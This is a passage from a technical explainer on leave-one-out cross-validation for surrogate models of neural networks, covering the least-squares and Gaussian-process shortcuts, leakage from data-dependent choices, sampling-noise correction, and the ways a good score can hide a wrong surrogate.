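The replacement argument also proves this formula. If the output at $x_i$ were $g_{-i}(x_i)$, including the point would not change the fit, so its coefficient $\alpha_i$ would be zero. Replacing the actual output with $g_{-i}(x_i)$ lowers it by $r_i$, which lowers $\alpha_i$ by $r_i[K^{-1}]_{ii}$. Setting the lowered coefficient to zero and solving for $r_i$ gives the formula. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, trace the shortcut to a 1983 paper by Dubrule and prove it by inverting *K* in blocks.

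For the five ReLU measurements, the kernel exp(−|*x* − *x′*|) gives a leave-one-out score of 0.10. The surrogate refitted without the measurement at *x* = 2 predicts 0.37 there, while the network outputs 2.

The formula is exact if the kernel's settings stay fixed and the process has a known mean, which is zero here. Ginsbourger and Schärer extend it to a trend with estimated coefficients. People usually estimate the kernel's settings, such as how quickly similarity falls with distance, from the same outputs. If those estimates stay fixed, the left-out output influences its own prediction through them. Avoiding this requires estimating the settings again in each of the *n* refits.

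### Leaving out several points at once

Some measured points are near copies of each other, such as several rewordings of one prompt. Leaving out one of them tests very little if the others stay in, so the whole group should be left out together. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) discusses the same problem with brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people are only 30 independent units for a claim about new people.

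Both shortcuts have versions for a group *B*. For least squares, the held-out residuals are

$$r_B=(I-H_{BB})^{-1}e_B$$

where $H_{BB}$ contains the rows and columns of *H* that belong to the group. Leaving out *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 together in the ReLU example gives held-out residuals of 1 and 2. The three remaining outputs are all zero, so the refitted line is flat. In an application to locating a contaminant, Ginsbourger and Schärer found that grouping clustered observations improved both the assessment of the model and the fitting of its parameters. They also found that the speed advantage over real refits declines steeply as the groups get larger and fewer.

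### When leverage reaches 1

A leverage of 1 means that the surrogate passes through the point whatever the output is there. In ordinary least squares, this happens when a coefficient depends on that point alone. Tipton gives the example of a category with one member. For a surrogate of a language model, an example could be a word masked in only one measured prompt. Removing that prompt leaves no evidence about the word's effect, so infinitely many refits fit the remaining prompts equally well and the held-out residual is undefined. In the earlier |*x*| example, the quartic through five points has a leverage of 1 at every point.

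If a point has leverage 1, the remaining points can't determine one of the surrogate's coefficients. It is better to measure more points or remove that coefficient than to skip the point and average the rest, which would hide where the surrogate has the least support. A ridge penalty also makes the refit unique by setting the unsupported coefficient to zero, but the score then partly depends on that choice. Computed leverages are rarely exactly 1, so code should flag values very close to 1. Otherwise it may divide one rounding error by another and report the result as a residual.

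### What each refit has to repeat

The shortcuts account for a point's influence on the coefficients but not for its influence on earlier choices, such as which features to include. Baygin and colleagues state that every data-dependent operation must exclude the observations used to estimate performance. For a surrogate, this requirement covers any choice that depends on the black box's outputs at the measured points.

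An artificial example shows how much can leak. Suppose a network gives 0 at three measured points and 1 at three others, and an analyst has 64 yes-or-no features, one for each possible pattern over the six points. The analyst picks the feature that best matches the outputs and fits a line to it. One feature matches perfectly, and its opposite gives the same surrogate. If the analyst keeps that feature in all six refits, every held-out residual is zero and the leave-one-out score is 1.

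If each refit picks its feature again, two surrogates match the five remaining outputs perfectly but disagree about the one left out. Choosing between them at random gives an error of 1 half the time, so the expected leave-one-out error is 0.5. The variance of the outputs is 0.25, so the corresponding score is −1. The network's outputs contained no noise. The earlier perfect score came entirely from using the left-out output to choose the feature.

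Medical researchers know this problem well because they often have thousands of gene measurements and few patients. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that selecting features on all the samples can produce error rates of zero even when the labels are random. *Recursive SVM feature selection and sample classification for mass-spectrometry and microarray data* notes that changing a single case in a small sample can change the selected features.

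LIME's original procedure uses the outputs twice, first to select features and then to set their coefficients. The shortcut accounts only for refitting the coefficients. By default, the lime package adds features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest product of weight and value in the explained input. Either kind of selection should be repeated in every refit, because otherwise the held-out output influences which features are chosen. According to *Applications of Machine Learning in Human Microbiome Studies*, this leak can be expected to go unnoticed in large, balanced datasets but may be quite significant in small ones. The shortcut should be accurate enough with 5,000 samples and ten candidate features, but probably not with 30 agent runs and dozens of candidates.

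Engineers often choose polynomial terms in a way that has this leak. The usual method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, ranks candidate terms using the outputs at all the measured points, adds them in that order and keeps the set with the lowest shortcut error. They tested two ranking methods on a simulated truss with ten uncertain inputs, using 50 measured points and repeating the test 100 times. On fresh points, the average R² was 0.96 for one method and −6.2 for the other. Both methods set the number of terms by minimising the shortcut error, so a low value evidently did not prevent the failure. To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues add a second, outer layer of cross-validation that repeats the ranking each time.

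**Penalty tuning.** Analysts often try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest leave-one-out error, but the left-out points then help to choose the penalty. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) is about how much one observation can affect that choice. Analysts can avoid this by actually removing each point in turn and using the shortcut to tune λ on the remaining *n* − 1. With 30 points and 20 candidate penalties, this takes 600 fits, compared with 17,400 if the tuning also used real refits.

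Setting λ in advance avoids the extra loop. Tipton suggests λ = *p*(1 − *R*²)/*R*², where *p* is the number of standardised features and *R*² is the share of variance that the analyst expects them to explain. Ten features and an expected *R*² of 0.8 give λ = 2.5. In Tipton's simulations, setting λ by cross-validation rather than with this formula improved the out-of-sample *R*² by 0.016 on average, and by 0.048 with 30 observations. Those simulations had random noise, whereas a surrogate's errors are systematic, so the formula is only a reasonable starting point for explaining a network.

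**Standardisation.** According to *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), LIME rescales each feature by its standard deviation before selecting features and fitting the ridge regression. Rescaling does not change the predictions of ordinary least squares, but it changes how strongly a penalty acts. In the ReLU example, the variance of the inputs is 2 with all five points and 1.25 without *x* = 2, so a penalty of 1 on the standardised slope is equivalent to a penalty of 2 on the original slope in the full fit and 1.25 in the refit. A scale computed from all five points therefore leaks information about the left-out point into the refit. The leak is usually small because it involves only the inputs, and using a scale from separate data removes it.

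If the splits of a decision tree were fixed, each leaf would predict the average of its points, and a point in a leaf of *m* points would have a leverage of 1/*m*. But the outputs determine the splits as well as the averages, so each refit has to regrow the tree from scratch, including any pruning or choice of depth.

The loop can't repeat a decision that a person made after looking at the results. If an analyst plots the outputs, sees a curve and switches from a line to a quadratic, every refit uses a quadratic. The leave-one-out error then applies only to fitting the quadratic and doesn't account for how the analyst chose it.

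### Pseudocode

For a global surrogate with data-dependent steps, every step goes inside the loop:

```
for i in 1..n:
    train   = all measured points except i
    scale   = standardise(inputs of train)
    terms   = select_terms(train, scale)
    penalty = tune_penalty(train, scale, terms)
    g_i     = fit(train, scale, terms, penalty)
    r[i]    = f(x[i]) - g_i(x[i])

E_LOO = mean(r^2)
V     = mean((y - mean(y))^2)
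score = 1 - E_LOO / V
```

Here `y` is the stored list of outputs, and `f(x[i])` is the stored output at one point. For a local linear surrogate with its features, scaling, kernel width and penalty fixed in advance, one fit is enough:

```
w    = exp(-distance(x, x0)^2 / sigma^2)
A    = X' W X + penalty * P
beta = solve(A, X' W y)
e    = y - X beta

for i in 1..n:
    h[i] = w[i] * X[i]' inverse(A) X[i]
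    if h[i] > 0.999999: report the point and stop
    r[i] = e[i] / (1 - h[i])

E_LOO = sum(w * r^2) / sum(w)
y_bar = sum(w * y) / sum(w)
V     = sum(w * (y - y_bar)^2) / sum(w)
score = 1 - E_LOO / V
```

The second version computes each leverage separately because the full matrix *H* has *n*² entries, or 25 million for LIME's default of 5,000 samples. A useful check before relying on the shortcut is to refit without two or three of the points and compare the held-out residuals with those from the shortcut.

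## Reading the number

The loop and the shortcuts each produce one error and one score. What these numbers estimate depends mainly on where the measured points came from.

### What the error estimates

If the measured points are independent draws from the region of claim, each left-out point can stand in for a new input. The squared held-out residual therefore has the same expected value as the squared error, at a new input, of a surrogate fitted to *n* − 1 random points. This is true for every *i*, and averaging doesn't change it:

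$$\mathbb{E}\left[E_{\text{LOO}}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(f(x)-g_{n-1}(x)\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $g_{n-1}$ is a surrogate fitted to *n* − 1 random points and *x* is one more random draw. Fitting to *n* − 1 points instead of *n* makes the estimate slightly conservative, as Stone pointed out. *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso* (2025) notes that averaging over many splits of the data can reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias. With dozens of random points and a few coefficients, the bias is small.

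The right-hand side is an average over all the surrogates that different draws would have produced, but people usually want the error of the surrogate they have. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows that this difference matters for least squares. If the outputs follow a linear relation plus Gaussian noise, then for given inputs the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals, and the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, which are independent of the residuals in this setting. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that this particular fit has a lower true error than average.

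The proof assumes noise, so it doesn't apply to a deterministic network. For such a network, the error comes from the surrogate's form, which can't match *f*, and from the choice of points, which can move the fit away from the best surrogate of that form.

For the ReLU network, the best line over the uniform distribution on [−2, 2] is 0.5 + 0.5*x*. Its mean squared error is 1/12, or 0.083, and its score is 0.80, which more measurements cannot improve. The line fitted to the five measured points, 0.6 + 0.5*x*, is 0.1 too high everywhere. This adds only 0.01 to the error and lowers the true score to 0.78, so nearly all of the error comes from using a line.

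### Noise in sampled outputs

A language model that samples its answers adds noise. Analysts often summarise its behaviour as a rate, such as how often it refuses a prompt. If the true rate is *p* and the analyst estimates it from *m* independent samples, the estimate has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. For *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 20, this is 0.0125. Even a surrogate that predicted every true rate exactly would have a leave-one-out error of about that size.

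The noise at a held-out point is independent of the refit, which used only the other points. The expected squared residual therefore splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(p_i-g_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)^2\right]+\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{m}$$

The first part is the surrogate's error about the true rate. To estimate it, the analyst subtracts the second part, averaged over the measured points, from the leave-one-out error. The true rates are unknown, but $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/(m-1)$, where $\hat p_i$ is the measured rate, is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance at point *i*. The variance *V* in the denominator of the score contains almost as much noise, (*n* − 1)/*n* of that average, so the analyst corrects it in the same way.

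For example, a test on 30 prompts with 20 samples each might give a leave-one-out error of 0.020 and an output variance of 0.060. The uncorrected score is 1 − 0.020/0.060 = 0.67. The sampling noise averages 0.010, a little below its maximum of 0.0125 because some of the rates are far from one half. Subtracting this noise from both figures leaves an error of 0.010 and a variance of 0.050, which raises the score to 0.80. Without the correction, a perfect surrogate would score only about 0.83.

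*Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) describes the same subtraction in general terms, where subtracting a specified irreducible noise from the cross-validation loss estimates the model's own error. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they predict brain recordings, and they use repeated trials to estimate a "noise ceiling", the best score the noise permits. One estimator in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) correlates a single trial with the average of the others. The noise variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of trials in it. More samples per prompt help a surrogate in the same way, and going from 20 to 80 cuts the noise variance to a quarter.

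The subtraction rightly leaves in the errors that noise causes in the coefficients, because those errors are part of the surrogate that people will read. These errors can be large. If the surrogate has the right form and every output has noise variance σ², the expected squared held-out residual for a run with leverage $h_i$ is σ²/(1 − $h_i$). A quadratic with 15 coefficients and 30 agent runs has an average leverage of 0.5, so its expected leave-one-out error is at least 2σ². Subtracting σ² leaves at least σ² of real error. Tipton uses the leverages to calculate expected scores before any outcomes are collected, so an analyst could learn in advance that 30 runs are too few.

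The correction fails if points share noise, for example because every prompt contains the same randomly chosen demonstrations. With one sample per prompt, the noise estimate is undefined (0/0). The corrected error can also be negative, which means the measurements are too noisy to show how good the surrogate is.

### Too high when the points are few and spread out

Deleting a point from a designed set leaves a gap, which can make the leave-one-out error much too high. The table shows the size of this effect for a least-squares line fitted to the ReLU network at equally spaced points from −2 to 2. The true values are for the uniform distribution on the same interval.

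| Measured points | Leave-one-out error | True error | Leave-one-out score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.093 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 17 | 0.13 | 0.084 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 33 | 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The true score barely changes, while the leave-one-out score rises from 0.19 to 0.77. Someone who saw only the leave-one-out scores might think the extra measurements had greatly improved the line. Much of the excess error comes from the end points. With five points, the refit without *x* = 2 has to extrapolate from 1 to 2, but the reported line never extrapolates within the region.

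Engineers have seen the same effect with more flexible surrogates. In *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes*, Iooss and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to a function of two inputs, cos(10*x*₁) + sin(10*x*₂) + *x*₁*x*₂, on the unit square. They started with a Latin hypercube of 10 points and added points until they had 40. For each surrogate, they calculated a reference score by averaging over 100 test samples of 1,000 points each. With fewer than 30 measured points, the leave-one-out score was far lower than the reference. They attribute this to the strong effect each deletion has on the fit when there are so few points. They also point out that a space-filling design loses the geometry that made it a good design when a point is removed.

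Pronzato and Rendas (2025), in *Weighted Leave-One-Out Cross Validation*, reach the same conclusion for noise-free functions and well-spread points, and propose a remedy. They treat the unknown function as a random draw from a Gaussian process, which lets them calculate how the squared error at any unmeasured input relates to the squared held-out residuals. They then use those residuals to predict the squared error at each input, and average the predictions over the region of claim. In their experiments, this estimate was significantly more precise than the plain average. It also adjusts automatically if the measured points follow a different distribution from the region of claim.

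The method requires predictions that are linear in the measured outputs. Least squares with fixed terms and a Gaussian process with fixed settings both meet this condition, but a decision tree doesn't. The method is also unreliable for extreme errors, such as a high quantile of the squared error. For a small surrogate of a network, it may be simpler to query the network at a few extra test points in the gaps between the points used for fitting.

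### Too low after a search

Trying many surrogates and keeping the one with the lowest leave-one-out error creates the opposite bias. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true error of 0.10, and their leave-one-out errors vary around it independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 20 will be about 0.063 on average, although that surrogate is no better than the others. Real candidates usually share many terms, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller for the same number of candidates. But a search through polynomial terms can involve thousands of candidates, and the bias grows with the number tried.

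The remedy is to repeat the entire search in every refit, including the comparison of leave-one-out errors. The general pseudocode above serves as an outer validation loop that does this if `select_terms` and `tune_penalty` run their own validation inside each refit. The inner errors are then used to choose the surrogate, and the outer errors to assess it.

*Surrogate modeling of indoor down-link human exposure* (Liu, Lesselier and colleagues, 2019) tested the outer loop on a simulation of how much radiation a person's body absorbs from a WiFi box in a room. The six inputs were the position of the box and the position and orientation of the person. There were 350 simulations, each of which took about three hours. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of selecting polynomial terms, and repeatedly set aside some simulations as an independent test.

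The first method, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly adds the term most correlated with the surrogate's remaining error. With all 350 simulations, it kept 308 of 8,008 candidate terms and had an in-sample R² of 1.0000. Its inner leave-one-out score averaged close to 1 at every sample size tried, from 175 to 325, but its score on the independent test points stayed below 0.16. The second method, least angle regression, is less greedy and kept 78 of 5,005 terms. Its outer score on the full data was 0.68, lower than its inner score.

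The outer scores were close to the independent test scores and usually slightly lower, which is safer than being higher. Building one surrogate took less than ten seconds, so the outer loop of 350 searches would take less than an hour, or a third of the time needed for one more simulation.

Liu and colleagues then described the person's position relative to the box, which reduced the six inputs to four. The outer scores rose to 0.90 for least angle regression and 0.83 for matching pursuit. An outer score is therefore useful for judging a change like this. But if someone tried dozens of descriptions and kept the one with the best outer score, that score would become optimistic for the same reason the inner score is.

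Software for polynomial surrogates often applies a small-sample correction instead. Let *P* be the number of terms kept and Ψ the table of their values at the *n* measured points. The correction multiplies the leave-one-out error by

$$\left(1-\frac{P}{n}\right)^{-1}\left(1+\operatorname{tr}\left[(\Psi^\top\Psi)^{-1}\right]\right)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the terms are standardised and roughly uncorrelated at the measured points, the factor is about (1 + *P*/*n*)/(1 − *P*/*n*), or 1.9 for 15 terms and 50 points. Minini and Wasem use it to avoid underestimating the error on small designs.

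The factor depends on how many terms the search kept, not how many it tried. With 308 terms and 350 points, the first bracket alone multiplies the error by more than eight. The inner scores that Liu and colleagues report for matching pursuit include the correction and were still close to 1. The correction can also make the score less accurate when there was no search. For the line through five ReLU points, it changes the score from 0.19 to −0.81, although the true score is 0.78.

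### How uncertain the estimate is

The obvious standard error, the standard deviation of the *n* squared held-out residuals divided by √*n*, relies on the residuals being independent. They are not, because any two refits share most of their points, and each point helps to fit the surrogates that the other points test. Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten-fold cross-validation of a penalised logistic regression on 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. The nominal 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct.

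Bengio and Grandvalet proved earlier that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the standard error. Bates and colleagues therefore repeat the whole cross-validation on subsets of the data and compare its estimates with the errors on the held-out points. In many of their examples, this gave intervals with roughly the right coverage. The method requires many runs with many fits each, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is about reducing that computation.

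The simple formula is still common. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) uses a standard error that assumes independent errors, partly because the nested method would take much more computation. The paper argues that the approximation should be reasonable in its setting and that its main conclusions don't depend on exact coverage. This defence is fair when a conclusion would hold even with much wider intervals, but it is harder to make for a surrogate fitted to 30 points.

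A standard error does not account for bias. In the five-point ReLU example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.22, so the 90% interval for the error runs from 0.16 to 0.88, which excludes the true error of 0.093. The interval also has no clear meaning in this example, because a standard error describes how the result would vary between random samples, and measuring a deterministic network on the same grid again would give the same result.

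A score from fresh test points is also uncertain. In an eight-input example from Iooss and colleagues, a Gaussian process fitted to 40 points had a true score of 0.83. Tests with 50 random points gave scores with a 90% range of 0.79 to 0.91. Some random points may fall close to the 40 fitted points, where prediction is easy. Fifty test points placed in the gaps between the fitted points gave a score of 0.85.

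Comparing two surrogates is often easier than estimating the error of either, because both tend to do badly at the same points. Subtracting their squared held-out residuals point by point and averaging the differences is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Lei extends this idea to many candidates, producing a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability in large samples. If the set includes a line as well as a complicated polynomial, the data don't justify giving readers the polynomial.

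### Looking at the individual errors

The same leave-one-out error can come from very different residuals. Thirty held-out residuals of 0.1 give a mean squared error of 0.01, and a single residual of 0.55 with 29 zeros gives almost the same value. The first surrogate is slightly wrong everywhere, while the second may be right over most of the region and badly wrong in one place.

Plotting the signed held-out residuals against each input variable shows where the errors are. For a local surrogate, it is also useful to plot them against distance from the explained input. Scattered residuals may be just noise if the outputs were sampled from a language model. If the network is deterministic, every residual comes from the surrogate's form or the choice of points, so any pattern is worth explaining.

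The held-out residuals of the five-point ReLU line fall from 1.00 to −0.75 and then rise back to 1.00 from left to right, so the line is too high in the middle and too low at the ends. An analyst who saw this pattern could add a quadratic term or a bend at zero, and the bend would make the surrogate match the network exactly. The analyst could not tell what to change from the score of 0.19 alone.

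The leverages help to distinguish error caused by the line being the wrong form from error caused by having too few measurements. At *x* = 0, the leverage is low and the residual is large with or without that point, so the line doesn't fit there. At *x* = 2, the leverage is high and deleting the point more than doubles the residual, so much of the held-out error comes from losing the point. More measurements near *x* = 2 would reduce that part of the error, but they wouldn't make the line fit at *x* = 0.

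### Where the thresholds come from

Some authors treat a score above 0.7 as good enough. Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*, write that engineers often consider a surrogate above this value satisfactory, and cite the paper by Iooss and colleagues. But that paper doesn't state a threshold of 0.7. It compares two ways of placing the measured points for a five-input test function, which score about 0.6 and 0.8, and remarks that in industry such a difference separates "bad" surrogates from good ones. The 0.7 threshold may have arisen because it is halfway between those scores.

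The paper doesn't support a general threshold of 0.9 either. Although 0.8 was a good score for one function, for another, with two inputs, the paper describes surrogates scoring about 0.95 as very competitive and those scoring about 0.9 as incomplete. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) calls leave-one-out the standard error measure for polynomial surrogates of this kind, but its discussion of accuracy measures sets no cut-off. It emphasises accuracy in the parts of the input space that carry most of the probability.

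A fixed threshold is hard to defend because the score depends on how much the outputs vary. A mean squared error of 0.01 gives a score of 0.75 if the output variance is 0.04, and 0.95 if the variance is 0.20. Widening the region of claim can therefore raise the score without making the surrogate more accurate.

The score is more useful when converted back into the units of the output. The typical (root-mean-square) error is the standard deviation of the outputs times $\sqrt{1-\text{score}}$. This is 55% of the standard deviation at a score of 0.7, 32% at 0.9 and 10% at 0.99. If a network's predictions of borrowers' default risk have a standard deviation of 0.2, a surrogate with a score of 0.9 is typically wrong by 0.06. That may be accurate enough to explain why one borrower's predicted risk is 0.7 and another's is 0.1, but not to explain a difference of 0.05.

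## How a low error can hide a wrong surrogate

Converting a score into the units of the output makes it easier to judge, but the score still applies only to inputs like the measured ones. A surrogate can have a leave-one-out error of zero and still be wrong across half of the region it is claimed to cover.

### What the measured points leave open

The leave-one-out error depends only on the measured inputs and the network's outputs there. Suppose two networks give the same outputs at those inputs but differ everywhere else. The same fitting procedure then returns the same surrogate, the same refits and the same error for both. The surrogate can't be right about both networks away from the measured inputs, and no calculation on the measured outputs can show which one it is wrong about.

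*SIFT* (2026) proves a similar result for tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention in a test, any detector that uses only those responses must give both the same score.

The same problem arises with one network and several surrogates. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observe in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many local surrogates, including ones fitted to neighbouring inputs, often explain a given input almost equally well. A good score at one input therefore doesn't single out one explanation. They use this overlap to replace hundreds of local explanations with about five.

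An integral shows what is missing. Let *p* be the distribution of inputs in the region of claim and *q* the distribution that the measured points came from. The error over the region differs from the error over the sampled distribution by

$$\int \bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2p(x)\,dx-\int \bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2q(x)\,dx=\int \bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

At best, the leave-one-out error estimates the second term on the left. Wherever *q* is zero and *p* is not, the measurements put no limit on the difference. An analyst who wants to close the gap without new measurements has to assume something:

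- **The distributions are the same.** If *p* = *q*, the difference is zero. This is the case of independent draws from the region of claim.
- **The sample covers the whole region.** If no kind of input is more than *C* times as common in the region as in the sample, the error over the region is at most *C* times the sampled error. If the sample leaves out part of the region entirely, no finite *C* exists.
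- **The network is smooth.** If its output can change only so fast, it can't move far from a nearby measurement.
- **The network has a known form.** If someone knew that the network was linear in one input, two measurements would determine it.

Another possible assumption is simplicity. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model fitted to limited data stays right on new kinds of input. Its theory assumes either that the true model is simpler than every wrong alternative by a fixed margin, or that models almost as simple as the true one make similar predictions. This is doubtful for surrogates because people choose a surrogate for being simpler than the network, so the simplest function that fits the measurements may well not be the network.

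### A perfect score for the wrong line

If we instead measure the same ReLU network, *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, its outputs equal its inputs and the least-squares line is *g*(*x*) = *x*. Removing any one point leaves four others on the same line, so every refit is also *g*(*x*) = *x* and every held-out residual is zero. The leave-one-out error is therefore 0 and the score is 1.

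Now suppose the region of claim is the uniform distribution on [−2, 2]. The surrogate is exact for positive inputs, but for negative ones it gives *x* where the network gives 0. Its mean squared error is

$$\frac14\int_{-2}^{0}x^2\,dx=\frac23$$

The network's outputs have a variance of 5/12 over the region, so the true score is 1 − (2/3)/(5/12) = −0.6. A surrogate that always gave the average output would do better. The line's slope is also a misleading explanation, because it implies that raising *x* always raises the output, when *x* has no effect on the network's output over half the region.

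The earlier five-point line had a leave-one-out score of only 0.19 but a true score of 0.78 over the same region. Someone who chose between the two lines by their leave-one-out scores would pick the wrong one. Each score is calculated on a different set of points, so the two can't be validly compared.

More measurements between 0.5 and 1.5 would not help, because even five thousand of them would give the same line and the same perfect score. Knowing that the network is smooth would help only a little. If its output never changes faster than its input, the network must follow the line exactly between 0.5 and 1.5, because any deviation would make it too steep somewhere. But at *x* = −2, its output could still be anything from −2 to 3.

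Random draws from the whole region would usually prevent this failure. The chance that 30 uniform draws from [−2, 2] all land on the positive side is about one in a billion. Random draws are much less reliable when the unusual behaviour is confined to a small part of the region. If that part covers a fraction ε of the region, *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 30 draws, the probability is 21% if the part covers 5% of the region and 74% if it covers 1%.

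### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Clustered measurements can also raise the score without adding information. Querying the ReLU network twice at each of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 leaves the least-squares line at 0.6 + 0.5*x*, because it doubles every line's total squared error and so doesn't change which line has the smallest total. But the score rises from 0.19 to 0.65.

The leverages explain the rise. With *c* copies of every point, each copy has only 1/*c* of the original leverage, so the held-out residual becomes

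$$r_i=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i/c}$$

As *c* grows, this approaches the ordinary residual $e_i$, and the leave-one-out score approaches the in-sample R².

| Copies of each point | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 0.78 |

Leaving out both copies of a point together brings the score back to 0.19. The copies needn't be exact. If the two queries in each pair are 0.1 apart (at 1.95 and 2.05, for example), leaving out single points gives a score of 0.66, and leaving out pairs gives 0.21.

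In this example the inflated score is closer to the true score of 0.78 only by luck. Duplicates are misleading for the quartic through the five measurements of |*x*|. Its leave-one-out error was undefined with single measurements. With two copies of each, the curve still passes through the remaining copy when the other is left out, so every held-out residual is zero and the score is 1. The quartic's true score is 0.90 on [−2, 2] and −2.4 on [−3, 3]. Even a lookup table that stored the five outputs and returned zero for every other input would get a perfect score on the duplicated data.

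The estimated error may be too low if the test points are not independent of the points used for fitting, according to the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for analysing uncertainty in simulations.

Leave-one-out error can be misleadingly low when the data include rewordings of the same prompt, because the surrogate is still fitted to the other wordings of the prompt left out. Suppose someone measures how often a model refuses ten different requests, each in 20 wordings. If the wording matters little, a surrogate with enough coefficients can learn one refusal rate per request. Its leave-one-out score may then be close to 1 even though nobody has tested it on an eleventh request. Perturbations cause the same problem when an analyst makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of each of ten inputs and fits one global surrogate to all of them. The leave-one-out error then measures the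 surrogate's accuracy only near those ten inputs, not in the space between them.

Repeated data can change the surrogate as well as its score. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. A transcoder is a simpler, sparser replacement for one layer of a network. Without repeated data, the transcoder learned the two ReLU units per input that the layer uses. When one input made up 5% of the data, it also learned a unit, absent from the original layer, that activated on that input and reproduced the answer for it. The effect needed both repetition and a penalty that favours few active units, because memorising the repeated input let the transcoder handle it with fewer of them. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but the toy network is simple enough to show the discrepancy clearly.

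### Flexible surrogates outside a dense cluster

A high-degree polynomial can fit the measured range better than a line, but its error can grow much faster outside that range. Suppose we measure the |*x*| network at thousands of points spread evenly between −1 and 1 and fit polynomials of increasing degree. With so many points, the leave-one-out score is almost equal to the in-sample R², and both accurately measure the fit on that interval.

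| Surrogate | Leave-one-out score | Output at *x* = 1.5 | Output at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | 0.94 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Degree 4 | 0.98 | −0.3 | −6.4 |
| Degree 6 | 0.99 | 7.7 | 58 |
| The network itself | – | 1.5 | 2 |

Degree 6 has the better score and is the right choice for inputs between −1 and 1. At *x* = 2, however, choosing degree 6 raises the error from about 2 to 56. The extra terms, in *x*⁴ and *x*⁶, help the polynomial follow the sharp bend at zero more closely. They nearly cancel inside the interval but not outside it.

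Failures this large are easy to expose with a measurement in the right place. Adding one at *x* = 2 to the 5,000 others would lower the degree-6 score from 0.99 to about −6.5, because the refit without that point is the old surrogate, which has an error of 56 there.

### How weights and averages hide errors

A local surrogate can fail at measured points and still score well, because the distance weights can almost remove those errors from the score. For example, the weighted line that explains the ReLU network at *x* = 1, with a kernel width of 1, is roughly 0.06 + 0.95*x* and had a leave-one-out score of 0.96. At *x* = −2, the line gives −1.85, while the network gives 0.

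That error is nearly as large as the whole range of the network's outputs at the five points, but the weight at *x* = −2 is about 0.0001, so in the weighted average an error of 1.85 there counts as much as an error of 0.02 at *x* = 1. If all five points count equally, the same line has an R² of −0.33.

The score of 0.96 is correct for the surrogate's neighbourhood, which the kernel defines. But it can mislead a reader who sees the explanation without the kernel. "Raising *x* by 1 raises the output by 0.95" is a good description near *x* = 1 and a bad one at *x* = −2, and the score is the same whichever point the reader has in mind.

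A narrow kernel also leaves few effective points to test the neighbourhood itself. This is a particular risk with LIME because, according to *GLIME* (2023), its samples generally lie far from the input being explained.

Equal weights don't fully remove the problem, because an average can be low while many inputs have large errors. On the Adult dataset of census records, Seppäläinen and colleagues compared a single linear surrogate of a neural network with sets of local ones. The single surrogate had a lower average error on unseen records than the full sets of local explanations, but its error exceeded the chosen tolerance for about 40% of the data points, a larger share than for the local sets.

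### The engineers' objection

Engineers who build surrogates of slow simulations have criticised leave-one-out for a related reason. Lin (2004), in *An Efficient Robust Concept Exploration Method and Sequential Exploratory Experimental Design*, calls it "theoretically inappropriate" for testing a surrogate's accuracy. Wang and Shan (2006), in *Review of Metamodeling Techniques in Support of Engineering Design Optimization*, explain the argument that leave-one-out measures how insensitive a surrogate is to losing information at its data points, which does not guarantee that the surrogate is accurate.

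Splitting the held-out residual into two parts makes this precise:

$$f(x_i)-g_{-i}(x_i)=\bigl[f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr]+\bigl[g(x_i)-g_{-i}(x_i)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary residual. The second is the change in the surrogate at $x_i$ when that point is left out of the fit. For a Gaussian process that passes through every measured point, the first bracket is always zero, so the leave-one-out error consists entirely of the surrogate's sensitivity to losing the point. For a line or a short polynomial, the error combines this sensitivity with lack of fit at the measured points.

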